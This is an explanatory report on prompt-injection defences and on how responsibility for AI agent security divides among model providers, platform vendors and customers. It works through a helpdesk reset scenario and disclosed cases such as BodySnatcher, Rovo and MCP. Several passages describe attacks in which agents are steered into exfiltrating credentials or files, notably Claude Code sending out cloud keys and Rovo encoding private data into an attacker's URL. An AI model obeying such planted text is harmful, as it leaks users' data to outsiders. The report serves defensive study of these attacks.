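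Debenedetti and colleagues developed CaMeL, in which the planning model writes a short program from the user's request. A second model reads untrusted text, such as the ticket, but cannot influence which steps the program takes. Each value carries a record of its source and permitted recipients, and CaMeL checks that record against a policy for each tool. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded, but it used nearly three times as much text input and output.

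FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, attaches two labels to data. One marks whether the data is trustworthy, and the other who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several sources gets the most restrictive combination of their labels. Suppose only supervisors and the fraud team may read a fraud flag, while all support staff, including supervisors, may read a ticket. For an answer based on both, the permitted readers are:

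{supervisors, fraud team} ∩ {supervisors, other support staff} = {supervisors}

If the agent tried to add this answer to the ticket, a FIDES policy could block it or ask the supervisor first, which could stop a fraud flag from leaking.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. When Costa and colleagues turned the policy checks off, attacks succeeded again, so FIDES's labels gave little protection without policies that used them.

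Microsoft has since added FIDES to its toolkit for building agents as an experimental feature, which *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May. If a developer forgets to label a tool's results, the toolkit treats them as trusted and public, which is risky for a connector that reads customers' tickets. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a way to send labels over MCP, which the company plans to propose as an addition to the protocol. GitHub's connector can already send labels this way, and Microsoft has published a gateway that adds them for other connectors. For each tool, somebody has to describe the output, write code that carries the labels across, and choose a policy.

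*SPA* (2026) extends the approach to agents that keep information between requests, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends it to attacks that pass from one agent to another.

The helpdesk agent is a hard case because it almost always starts by reading text from outside the company. In the simpler version of Microsoft's toolkit, one untrusted item makes everything that follows untrusted. If the reset tool were set not to run after untrusted input, every reset that began with a ticket would need approval. The toolkit can instead hide the ticket from the main model and provide summaries on request, but the ticket still has to influence what the agent does. Narisetty and colleagues regard such tasks as the deepest open problem for these defences.

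### Limits on outgoing traffic

A network filter restricts which outside addresses the agent's software can contact. It is useful when every other check fails to stop a harmful instruction. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving the company's coding agent, Claude Code, a malicious prompt. In 24 of 25 attempts, Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Because the employee had entered the prompt, there was no suspicious tool result to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network and file access would have stopped the attack.

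A network filter that allows only approved destinations can still let data reach an attacker. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, needed access to Anthropic's service, so the filter allowed it. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file could make Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service. The filter had checked the destination but not the account. Anthropic now also requires each request to carry a token belonging to the user's session.

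The retailer could make a similar mistake by allowing all traffic to its ticketing vendor, which may host accounts for many other companies. No filter on the agent's traffic would stop the stranger's reset link, because the retailer's own email system would send it.

### Human approval

A person can notice things that no policy covers. The support worker might find the new email address odd, or remember speaking to the customer the day before. An approval step is also easy to add.

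Its weakness is consent fatigue, the habit of clicking "allow" that NIST's specialists warned about. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests increased. The 93% does not prove carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of requests if only one in 100 were dangerous. The share of dangerous requests that users approve would be better evidence.

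Anthropic responded by asking users for permission less often. Restricting the files and network addresses Claude Code could reach cut permission requests by 84%. In a separate mode, a model approves actions in the user's place, though it misses about 17% of those that go beyond what the user wanted. Experienced users switched to automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often, so some may have found a better way to supervise it.

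The person approving a request also has to understand it. A programmer can often judge a command that would mean nothing to an office worker, and the retailer's support worker can judge an email address better than a database query. The prompt "Allow account reset?" gives her little information. A better prompt would include a warning that the address came from the ticket and differs from the one on file. Microsoft says data labels make such warnings possible, but admits that its toolkit's approval requests are still coarse.

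The application owner therefore shares responsibility for a bad approval. If a worker has to approve 200 routine resets a day, it is unfair to blame only her for missing the one that mattered. In its reply to NIST, Anthropic suggests showing users a short plan before the agent starts and pausing again before actions that are hard to undo. The retailer could approve ordinary resets automatically and ask a worker to review only those with a new address.

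### Logs

Logs could show what happened and whether the stranger had tried it elsewhere, though they would not save this customer's account. Suresh and Gao's design creates each log entry together with the decision it records, so the entry is more likely to match the decision. Kodathala's gateway links its log entries so that later changes are detectable. It can also erase a customer's data from an entry without breaking the links, which would help the retailer keep its deletion promises.

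Detecting an attack in the log is harder than recording it because, as in the Supabase demonstration, every call looks authorized. The retailer's security team would have to search for resets sent to addresses not on file.

Isolating an agent can make monitoring harder. Cowork originally ran inside a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software. This isolation also kept out the security software customers used to monitor employees' computers. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

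### What a gateway can guarantee

Suresh and Gao describe AGENTCAP's guarantee as deterministic, meaning that an action reaches a tool only if it satisfies the policy. This holds as long as the gateway works correctly and every call passes through it. But the customer needs a guarantee that strangers cannot take over her account, and even a perfectly enforced policy may not provide it.

The policy may lack the necessary rule. *Agenra* (2026) uses a proof checker to verify the core of its authorization system, but acknowledges that the system cannot enforce a requirement nobody wrote down. If the retailer never restricted reset addresses, even a mathematically verified gateway would allow the stranger's request.

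A rule can also rely on the wrong data. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks on tool calls, treats the structured fields in tool results as correct, so an attacker who can write to one of those fields can make a check give the wrong result. Suppose the retailer requires the account number in a reset to match the one on the ticket. If customers type that number when they open a ticket, the rule offers little protection.

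Even with good rules and good data, a series of permitted calls can together cause harm, as Kodathala acknowledges. For example, hostile text could make the agent look up one customer after another. Most gateways also don't check what the agent writes. If the agent wrongly told the worker that the customer had confirmed her new address, the worker might do the reset by hand.

Finally, attackers may find ways around a gateway that existing tests have missed. Narisetty and colleagues point to 12 earlier defences that tried to detect hostile text or train models to resist it. Most seemed almost perfect until researchers designed attacks against them, which succeeded more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, using a small model. Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%.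 This is encouraging, but they admit their attack may have been weak. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%. Narisetty and colleagues' company is building its own security tools on this approach.

Defenders of gateways can accept most of these points. Kodathala says only that a gateway stops a deceived model from exceeding the user's authority, not that it stops the deception. They can also reply that a gap in a policy is easier to fix than a weakness in a model, because a person can read the policy before anyone uses the agent, find the gap and close it for every later call. Retraining a model to resist one attack gives no assurance that it will resist the next.

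This is a good reply for rules that somebody can state precisely, such as where a reset link may go. It is weaker for decisions that depend on context, such as whether a customer's story is true, though employees get those wrong too. Much also depends on whoever writes the policy. *NOMOS* had to supply its own policies for AgentDojo, which came without any. A bank may already have procedures in writing to start from, while a retailer may rely on what experienced staff know.

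### Who can operate each control

If only one party can operate a control, that is a good reason to make that party responsible for operating it. Responsibility can also have other grounds, such as a vendor's choice of defaults, for which it bears some responsibility, as in the ServiceNow case.

The controls the retailer can operate depend on where each component runs. It can put a gateway in front of the database connector and the reset connector because it runs both. The ticketing connector runs on the platform vendor's systems, so the retailer can use only the settings and logs that the vendor provides. The retailer should find out what those are before signing the contract.

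The table applies to this arrangement. It omits the model provider because the retailer could keep all of these controls if it changed models.

| Control | Who can set it | Who can run it | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved connector list | The IT department | The agent platform | The IT department, by trying to attach an unapproved connector |
| Removal of unneeded tools | The application owner | The agent platform or a gateway | The application owner, again after each connector update |
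| Gateway checks on caller, tool and arguments | Data owners set the outer limit; the application owner narrows it | The IT department for the retailer's own connectors; the platform vendor for tickets | The security team, by attempting forbidden calls |
| Data-flow tracking | Connector providers supply labels; data owners decide who may read what; the application owner chooses tool policies | The agent platform, if it supports labels | The application owner, by including unlabelled and hostile data |
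| Limits on outgoing traffic | The platform vendor for its hosted service; the IT department for the retailer's servers | The same party in each case | The security team, with the vendor's permission for the hosted service |
| Human approval | The application owner | Support staff, using prompts from the agent platform | The application owner, by adding harmless test requests that staff should refuse |
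| Logs | The security team, within the vendor's settings for the hosted platform | The platform vendor and the IT department | The security team, by trying to reconstruct an earlier call |

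## How do published frameworks divide responsibility?

The retailer can work out who operates each control by looking at its own suppliers and servers. Industry groups and vendors have tried to answer this more generally, and most start from how cloud computing divides responsibility.

A cloud provider secures the systems it runs, while the customer is responsible for what it puts on them. The customer's share depends on the kind of service. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents computing power and is responsible for nearly everything on it. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also manages the environment where the customer's programs run. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer subscribes to a finished application and mainly manages who can use it and what data goes in. Google Cloud adds that customers can show auditors the controls they inherit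 from the provider, such as default encryption.

This leaves gaps even for ordinary software. Google admits that most cloud breaches result from misconfiguration and that the two sides' duties in handling an incident are hard to define. With agents, there is the further problem that harm often comes from both sides at once. If text in a ticket leads the helpdesk agent to reset the wrong account, the ticket and the reset tool belong to the retailer, but the model that acted on the text belongs to a supplier. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) argues that the cloud model maps a technology stack, while agents need a model that maps a decision, from what the business intended, through the authority it granted, to the consequences. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from an association of leading AI developers, adds that conventional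 controls were not designed for the risks of the model and its harness.

### CoSAI's layers and roles

CoSAI's framework, which its governing board approved on 26 May 2026, extends the cloud model to five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Requirements start at the top layer and pass down. If a regulator wants the retailer to record every account change, for example, the application has to produce that record and the platform has to store it.

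CoSAI also describes eight roles. The table fits them to the helpdesk agent.

| CoSAI role | Layer | For the helpdesk agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic platform and framework provider | Application, platform | The agent platform's vendor |
| Application developer | Application | The retailer's staff who configure the agent and write its reset connector |
| Data provider | Information | The customer-records team and the support department |
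| AI system user | Business and usage | Support staff |
| AI system governance | Business and usage | The retailer's risk and compliance staff |
| Model provider | Model provider | The company that trained the model |
| AI model serving | Platform | Whoever runs the model |
| AI platform provider | Platform | The cloud company that supplies the computing |

The list has no role for a connector provider. The platform vendor and the retailer's developers have other roles that cover their connectors, but the open-source project behind the database connector fits none of the eight well. Microsoft's guidance on extending Copilot does cover such a party. It makes a plugin's developer responsible for securing customers' data within the developer's own service.

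The customer's share of responsibility depends on the type of product. It is smallest for a managed application such as Microsoft Copilot, where the provider supplies the design, plugins, safety systems and model, and the customer configures the product and governs its data. On an agent platform, the provider supplies a tool catalogue and connectors, and the customer selects and configures them. A customer that runs everything on rented infrastructure is also responsible for the model, guardrails and monitoring.

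The helpdesk agent does not fit neatly into any one of these types. CoSAI expects such cases and suggests classifying each component separately. The vendor's ticketing connector resembles part of a managed application, while the database connector is closer to self-run infrastructure.

CoSAI's summary matrix is less helpful than these descriptions. The customer's entry is "shared" in 11 of its 20 combinations of layer and product type. The provider's entry is "provider-managed" in all 20, even for self-run infrastructure, where the customer's entry is "customer-owned". CoSAI defines "customer-owned" as the customer having full accountability and the provider offering no default controls, so the two entries contradict each other.

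Default settings are also hard to assign to either the provider or the customer. CoSAI lists ServiceNow's agents as a managed application, for which the provider handles orchestration and the customer handles configuration. The settings that let ServiceNow's agents find and recruit each other were part of the orchestration, but customers could configure them.

### Who answers for a connector?

CoSAI's more detailed tables assign each component to five parties. These are the entries that matter most for connectors:

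| Component | Model provider | Cloud or platform provider | Agent platform | Application developer | User or organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugins and data connections | Support | Support | Support | Accountable | Responsible |
| Integration security | Not involved | Support | Support | Accountable | Responsible |
| Identity and access management | Not involved | Responsible | Support | Support | Accountable |

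As these words are usually understood, the organisation connects the agent to its data and the application developer is accountable for that work. This causes little trouble at the retailer because it fills both roles. If an outside contractor had built the agent, though, the contractor would be accountable for connections that the retailer's staff set up.

The entries can make different parties accountable for the same fault. Suppose the database connector uses an overly broad account that can read all 40 tables. This is both a fault in a data connection, for which the application developer is accountable, and a fault in access management, for which the organisation is accountable.

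The last column also groups a support worker and the retailer as one party. Data owners have no column, although CoSAI says it added the information layer to include them.

CoSAI's worked example, the chatbot that leaks personal data, divides responsibility more clearly. The application developer is accountable for access controls. The organisation is accountable for its decisions about data and must have procedures for handling the incident. Among the suppliers, the model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting its known weaknesses, and the cloud provider is accountable for keeping its customers' systems separate so that the damage cannot spread.

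CoSAI aims to establish which controls failed and who must repair each one, rather than whose fault a leak was. This helps the people doing the repairs, but is less helpful when somebody has to answer for the leak as a whole. The example also assigns no tasks to the agent platform, which is odd given what CoSAI expects of the platform elsewhere.

### Is there only one accountable party?

CoSAI calls for exactly one accountable party for each activity. Its list of roles gives agent platforms "primary responsibility" for safety controls around tool execution and application developers a supporting role. But its table makes the developer accountable for plugins and data connections, with the platform in the supporting role. If the stranger's reset went through, the retailer could cite the list to argue that the vendor was responsible, and the vendor could cite the table to argue the reverse.

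Distinguishing between responsible and accountable parties removes some of this conflict. The platform vendor could be responsible for building a mechanism that pauses before a risky call, and the application developer could be accountable for enabling it for the reset tool. CoSAI's guidance on tool access supports this reading. It says that platforms implement permission frameworks, developers set access boundaries, and organisations define business rules and monitor tool use.

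But the distinction doesn't fully reconcile the two passages, because the table makes the organisation, not the platform, responsible for plugins. CoSAI also uses the words loosely, calling its document an accountability framework and then explaining that it answers "who is responsible".

CoSAI explicitly drops the rule for highly autonomous agents. It sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, adapted from a scale for self-driving cars, and shifts accountability for their behaviour as people have fewer chances to intervene.

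| Level | What people do | Helpdesk example | Accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0–L1 | Carry out or start each action | The agent explains a lockout and a worker resets the account | The user or organisation |
| L2 | Approve the agent's plan | A worker approves a proposed reset | The application developer |
| L3 | Monitor the agent | The agent resets accounts while staff watch | The application developer |
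| L4–L5 | Handle exceptions, or only review afterwards | The agent works through the ticket queue overnight | The application developer and the agent platform's provider together |

Moving accountability away from the worker at L2 is sensible, given consent fatigue. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* warns that requiring approval for every action shifts liability to people "placed in a position to fail".

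Shared accountability at the highest autonomy levels is harder to defend. The retailer could move the helpdesk agent from L3 to L4 by letting it run overnight, and the platform vendor would then share accountability for a decision it had no part in. CoSAI weakens this objection by keeping the organisation accountable for the boundaries of autonomous operation, and at L5 it advises organisations to write the vendor's accountability into the contract. The framework sets no penalties, so the vendor could ignore its share of accountability unless a contract or law enforced it.

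Two companies can also disagree about an agent's level if they use different scales. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* has four scopes, the highest for agents that start work by themselves. An agent that a worker starts and then leaves unattended is in AWS's third scope, but it is at L4 on CoSAI's scale if people handle only the exceptions. AWS uses its scopes to choose controls, not to name accountable parties, so the mismatch causes harm only if someone copies a level from one scale into a contract based on the other.

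CoSAI could restore its rule by dividing the agent's behaviour into smaller parts. It already does this for emergency stops. Application developers build the mechanism, and organisations are accountable for the policy on when to use it. The platform vendor could be accountable for whether a stop command works, and the developer for which actions the agent may take unsupervised. Some behaviour would still not fit into any part because nobody expected it.

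### An owner who cannot delegate

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026), released about four weeks after CoSAI's framework, assigns that remainder to a role it introduces, the "Agent Owner", who bears "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions".

The Cloud Security Alliance's general controls for AI divide 247 control objectives among five roles: cloud provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. Agent 3SRM maps these existing assignments onto ten layers of an agent system. *AI Agents* (2026), also from the Alliance, groups the layers into three domains, which cover infrastructure and knowledge, the agent's tools and execution, and governance. Agent 3SRM also defines chains of accountability for agents that delegate to other agents. These chains would matter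 in a case like ServiceNow's if the two agents had different owners.

The helpdesk agent's owner would presumably be the retailer and, within it, the manager of support systems. Because the owner cannot delegate accountability, the retailer could not tell a customer who lost her account to take the matter up with the model provider.

It is reasonable to hold the manager accountable for giving an agent with known weaknesses the power to reset accounts, even though she cannot retrain the model or rewrite the vendor's platform. Holding the owner accountable is harder to justify when a supplier hid a weakness or introduced it later, because the owner would then answer for something it could not control. In those cases, vendors may cite the owner's "ultimate" accountability as a reason to do nothing, although the control objectives would still give them duties of their own.

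The Alliance is a non-profit organisation that also sells training and certificates, so it may benefit from a framework detailed enough that people need training to use it. But it has less reason than a vendor to shift responsibility onto customers.

### Where vendors draw the line

Vendors tend to divide responsibility along the boundaries of their own products. Anthropic divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, but does not name an owner for any of them. Backslash Security, a security vendor, describes this as a shared responsibility model in which each layer has a different owner, though Anthropic supplies both the model and the harness in products such as Claude Code. Anthropic asks customers to think carefully about which tools, data and permissions they give an agent, and says that security depends on the choices of every party.

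The four layers help find a weakness, but they would not settle a dispute about who should have prevented it. Anthropic sells two of the layers, so it benefits from this vagueness. It acknowledges that there is no standard, independently verified way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection. This gap also affects CoSAI's framework, because a model provider can document its model's weaknesses, as CoSAI requires, and the retailer may still be unable to compare that model with a competitor's.

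Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives the customer much more to do. Its *Prompt injection security* makes customers of Amazon Bedrock, its service for running AI models, responsible for preventing prompt injection. The document compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input such as a website form. AWS supplies a secure database, and customers have to write programs that do not pass such commands to it.

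Prompt injection differs from SQL injection in what the customer can do to prevent it. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which prevent the database from treating a submitted value as a command. Language models have no equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison dangerous for this reason and argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

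AWS is therefore asking customers for something they cannot deliver. They can limit the damage, and David C mainly advises doing so with safeguards outside the model. AWS's security principles for agents give the same advice, and AWS sells such safeguards in its AgentCore product. It would be fair to make customers responsible for limiting what a successful injection can do. AWS's page on prompt injection also assigns no share of the duty to the companies that train the models. CoSAI's paper does, and its reviewers included an Amazon employee and staff from Anthropic, Cisco, Dell, Google and Meta, although CoSAI notes that the paper may not represent all its members' views.

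Google Cloud divides responsibility for its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform much as it does for other cloud services. Google secures the infrastructure and the platform, while customers manage access, secure their own applications and monitor them for incidents. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* covers Google's own MCP servers, for which Google is the connector provider. It warns that even a trusted MCP server can silently add tools, which an agent may be able to use without the customer's approval. Customers should review the tool list periodically and permit only specific tools.

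Customers can do this, but the operator of a server knows about a new tool first and could keep it switched off until each customer accepts it. Google argues that shared responsibility "stops short" and promotes what it calls shared fate, in which the provider helps more actively through secure starting configurations and access to insurance. Leaving new tools off by default would fit that idea.

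Microsoft generally makes whoever performs a task responsible for securing it. It recommends starting with finished products such as Copilot, which leave the customer with the least to secure. The advice is sound, though it also helps Microsoft sell Copilot. Companies that build agents with Microsoft's Agent Framework take on much more, because Microsoft makes their developers responsible for validating inputs, securing data flows and configuring tools. The framework runs every tool without user approval unless the developer requires it. CoSAI, by contrast, gives framework providers the primary responsibility for safe tool execution.

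### One failure, different answers

Suppose the stranger's reset in ticket 4821 goes through. The retailer investigates and finds that the model took the new email address from the ticket, the agent platform by default ran the reset tool without approval, and the reset connector accepted an address that was not on file.

CoSAI's framework divides responsibility among three organisations, and each has something to fix. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to text like the stranger's. The platform vendor has primary responsibility for safe tool execution, so it has to review its default. The retailer is responsible for what it allowed the agent to reach and for its response to the incident, and its developers are responsible for the connector.

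Under Agent 3SRM, the retailer, as Agent Owner, is responsible for the reset, whatever combination of faults caused it. The suppliers may still have control objectives to meet, but the customer does not have to find out which supplier failed before anyone will deal with her.

Both frameworks make the retailer responsible for the connector, and a change to the connector's code would have stopped this reset. They differ over who is responsible for the model and the platform's default. If the retailer is responsible for everything but repairs only its own connector, the vendor's other customers keep the same default. If each party is responsible only for its own component, the customer may wait while three organisations compare logs. The retailer could use Agent 3SRM to decide who deals with the customer and CoSAI's framework to decide who repairs what.

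A vendor that copied AWS's division into its contract would leave the retailer responsible for all three faults. The "customer" is also a different party at each step of the supply chain. If the vendor runs its platform on Amazon Bedrock, the vendor is AWS's customer and can pass the duty to prevent prompt injection on to the retailer through its own contract terms. The duty could then fall on the party that knows least about how the model works.

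Somebody also has to decide which of the agent's other resets to reverse. SiliconANGLE notes that restoring a database does not show which of an agent's actions were valid, and that reversing all of them could destroy legitimate work. At the retailer, the support department would have to separate genuine resets from fraudulent ones. CoSAI's column for the organisation includes that department but does not name it.

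### When the retailer runs the model itself

The model provider is harder to identify if the retailer downloads a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and runs the model on its own servers. CoSAI defines a model provider as a party that develops, trains, evaluates or tunes models, including one that significantly modifies a model for distribution. Downloading the weights therefore does not by itself make the retailer a model provider.

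For self-run systems, however, CoSAI gives the customer "full accountability for training data governance and model behavior". Accountability for model behavior is reasonable, because the retailer can test the model in its helpdesk agent and replace it if it behaves badly. But it is unreasonable to make the retailer accountable for training data governance, because it cannot govern data that another company collected and may never have disclosed. In a separate table, CoSAI more realistically leaves a model's built-in guardrails with the model provider, even when the customer runs the model.

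Splitting the role makes more sense. The original developer should keep the duties only it can perform, such as training the model to resist hostile text and documenting its weaknesses. The retailer takes over what a hosted service would have done. It must check that the weights are genuine and unaltered, isolate the system that runs them, filter inputs and outputs, and watch for newly discovered flaws.

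The filters are a large part of that work. A retailer that downloads only a model's weights does not get protection like the probes in Anthropic's stress test, so it has to build or buy its own.

A developer can replace a hosted model for every customer at once, but it cannot recall a model file that companies have already downloaded. It can only publish a better version, which the retailer has to test and install. Nobody can change the downloaded model without the retailer's knowledge. If the retailer trains the model further on its own tickets, the developer's published safety tests may no longer apply to the result, so the retailer has to repeat them.

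The manager of support systems probably cannot do this work, so the retailer needs to assign it to a team that can. Microsoft likewise makes customers who bring their own models responsible for securing them. A retailer without such a team would do better with a hosted model, although it would then depend on the provider's filters and update schedule.

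## When a connector flaw is disclosed, who is expected to fix it?

A vendor that hosts a connector writes the fix and installs it for everyone. For the retailer's open-source database connector, the project writes the fix and the retailer installs it. People seldom argue about that division, but they do argue when a researcher reports a problem and the maker replies that the product works as designed. Then nobody writes a fix, and customers have to protect themselves through their settings.

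### BodySnatcher

On 23 October 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni reported a flaw to ServiceNow that he named BodySnatcher. It let a stranger who knew an employee's email address act as that employee and give orders to the company's agents. Costello also showed that ServiceNow's agents could recruit each other, a less serious problem.

ServiceNow has a chatbot that employees can reach from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow itself. Before acting on a message, ServiceNow has to establish that it comes from a genuine integration, which proves itself with a secret, and which employee wrote it. When ServiceNow opened this route to outside AI agents, it shipped ready-made connections. AppOmni found that three of ServiceNow's choices combined badly:

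- The connections used the same secret at every customer, so anyone who learned it could use it anywhere they were active.
- They identified the employee by email address alone, with no second login step.
- ServiceNow supplied every customer with an example agent that could create records in any table.

The first two did limited harm by themselves. An attacker could send a message to support staff in a colleague's name, but could not see the reply. The example agent made the flaw critical because it would do anything the impersonated employee had permission to do. Costello impersonated an administrator and had the agent create a new account with the administrator role.

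Two apparent safeguards failed. Costello found that any active agent could run outside testing, although administrators generally believed that it first had to be deployed to a channel. Customers who had never used the example agent were therefore exposed too. The agent also worked in supervised mode and asked for confirmation before each change, but human approval only helps if the request goes to someone other than the person who gave the order. ServiceNow treated the attacker as the administrator, so the attacker could also send the confirmation, without seeing the question.

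ServiceNow fixed the flaw on 30 October, a week after the report. It replaced the shared credentials, removed the example agent and emailed its customers. On 12 January 2026, the flaw entered the public CVE catalogue, which numbers known software flaws, as CVE-2025-12420. The entry, which ServiceNow wrote and MITRE (2026) publishes, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

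What a customer had to do depended on where its copy of ServiceNow ran. ServiceNow updated most hosted copies itself. Companies that ran the software on their own servers had to upgrade two applications, one for AI agents and one for the chatbot's outside connections. AppOmni told hosted customers that they needed to do nothing. But according to MITRE's entry, ServiceNow had also sent updates to hosted customers with "unique configurations", and it advised any customer that had not yet applied one to do so. Hosted customers with unusual set-ups therefore had to check whether they had applied the update.

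The 74 days between the fix and the public entry gave self-hosted customers time to upgrade before attackers could read about the flaw. But many security teams find out what to fix by watching the CVE catalogue. A team that missed ServiceNow's email would not have found the flaw listed there until January.

### Rovo and the web-search switch

Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, searches Jira, Confluence and connected products such as Slack, using the permissions of whoever is signed in. In August 2026, two security companies each published a different way to make Rovo send an employee's data to an outsider, and Atlassian handled the two reports differently.

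The first used a link that opened Rovo with a prompt already filled in. According to Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), one click made Rovo carry out the attacker's instructions in the employee's name, with no warning. Atlassian fixed this on its own servers on 8 July, a month before Varonis published, so customers had nothing to install. The researcher who reported it received $6,000.

The second, described in PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, starts when a user uploads a file containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo gathers tickets and Confluence pages, adds their contents to a web address belonging to the attacker, and opens that address. The attacker then reads the text in the server's logs, while the user sees only the suggested ticket changes.

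PromptArmor tested this with Rovo's web search switched off for the whole organisation, and the attack still worked. The setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but not from opening pages. The Hacker News (2026) cautions that only PromptArmor had reported this bypass, and that Atlassian's page on the setting does not specify whether it covers addresses the assistant composes itself.

PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May and received a case number two days later. It wrote again in June and July, heard nothing more, and published on 5 August. Three days later, The Hacker News could not confirm that Atlassian had fixed the problem.

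Atlassian commented publicly in a statement for SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*. The article was about the link flaw, but much of the statement fits the document attack better. Atlassian said that an attacker needs a user to give Rovo untrusted content and that this kind of attack affects AI systems across the industry. It said customers should verify that content comes from a trusted source, and that it was working with them on protective controls and investing in others.

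PromptArmor's complaint is that Rovo opens an address it has just built from private data, and nothing checks the address first. Atlassian is right that no vendor can yet stop every prompt injection, but it could add this check without solving that problem, just as it did when it closed the link flaw.

The advice to verify content is also hard to follow. An employee cannot see hidden text in a document. PromptArmor lists support tickets among the other places an attacker could put the instructions, and a retailer cannot accept tickets only from people it trusts.

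Administrators can reduce the damage by limiting what Rovo can reach. They can block it for particular applications, and some Enterprise customers can also restrict it by user group. But Rovo is on by default for paid plans, and Varonis found that customers could not fully uninstall it. If several Jira applications share a site, blocking Rovo in one leaves its search and chat available as long as another has it enabled, according to The Hacker News. PromptArmor and Varonis both sell protection against such risks, so they have a reason to stress them, but Atlassian fixed the link flaw, which suggests it took at least that report seriously.

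### MCP and the command in the settings file

Developers usually build MCP hosts and connectors with the protocol's official software kits. To start a connector on the same machine, a kit runs whatever command the application gives it, often from a settings file. If an application lets outsiders influence that command, they can run their own programs on the machine with the application's access to databases and keys.

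OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* attributes the flaw to MCP itself. OX made more than 30 disclosures to affected projects in 2025 and 2026 and ran commands on six live platforms with real users. The figures in the title are weaker evidence, because downloads include repeated and automated installations and 200,000 is an upper estimate of vulnerable servers.

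OX Security asked Anthropic to change the kits. OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* proposes that developers set a list of permitted commands in advance, so that users can only choose from the list. A milder alternative would require developers to set a flag acknowledging that the application may run any command.

Anthropic declined to fix the flaw and described the behaviour as expected. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes the company's explanation that an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change", which the user can refuse. Anthropic later revised its security policy to advise caution with connectors started this way, and said that developers are responsible for securing their code. bdtechtalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that LangChain and Microsoft also called the behaviour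 expected.

Anthropic's explanation does not cover every case. OX Security used instructions hidden on a website to change the settings file in the coding tool Windsurf, and the new command ran without anyone approving it. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, let people change the same kind of setting without logging in, and OX found more than 915 copies of it on the public internet.

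These cases do not prove that the protocol is at fault either. Windsurf's maker let the agent edit the file without asking, and LangFlow's developers left the settings open. Any software that starts other programs from a settings file carries this danger, and local connectors need something to start them. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers take this view. In their security policy, they warn that the local connection is not a sandbox (an isolated space that limits what a program can reach) and make whoever deploys the connector responsible for isolating it with reduced privileges.

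Under the Model Context Protocol maintainers' guidance, companies whose hosts offer one-click installation of local connectors must show the user the exact command and get explicit approval before running it. They should also run the connector in a sandbox. Windsurf's agent made its change without one-click installation, so the approval rule may not strictly apply, but the user had no chance to see the command.

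OX's best argument is that if hundreds of teams each have to write their own protection, some of them will write it badly. Of the ten affected products it listed, three had patches at publication, one carried a warning, and for the other six OX had only reported the problem. Flowise, another tool for building agents, had already restricted which commands it would run, but OX got around the restriction in one step.

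OX exaggerates when it promises that a change to the kits would protect everyone at once. Each product would still have to adopt the new version, and some developers would set the flag without much thought. But OX has the stronger argument on the flag, at least. The flag would take little effort to add, it would put the warning in front of developers as they write the code, and reviewers could search for it later, whereas a security policy reaches only the people who read it.

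Anthropic had given MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, but OX still directed its demand to Anthropic, and Anthropic answered. Under the current policy, a researcher reports a flaw to the maintainers of the affected kit, who contact the other kits' maintainers so that all the fixes can be released together.

MCP's maintainers publish example connectors for developers to learn from, but MCP's *Security Policy* warns that the examples are not ready for production and that the project does not accept vulnerability reports about them. If the retailer's database connector began as a copy of one, the retailer may have to find and fix its flaws alone.

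A catalogue listing doesn't mean anyone has checked the connector. bdtechtalks reports that OX submitted a harmless test connector to 11 MCP catalogues, and that nine published it without a security review while GitHub rejected it.

### Defect or configuration?

ServiceNow treated BodySnatcher as a vulnerability but one agent recruiting another as intended behaviour, although the two cases have much in common. The CVE entry classes BodySnatcher as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a label that would fit the recruited agent about as well.

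One difference is that in BodySnatcher, ServiceNow treated a stranger as an administrator, which no customer could want. In the recruitment case, it identified everyone correctly, and some customers do want agents that find each other and share work. That is a reason to keep the feature, but not to turn it on for customers who never asked for it.

In all five cases, both sides could have prevented the harm, so asking who could have prevented it does not separate a defect from a configuration mistake.

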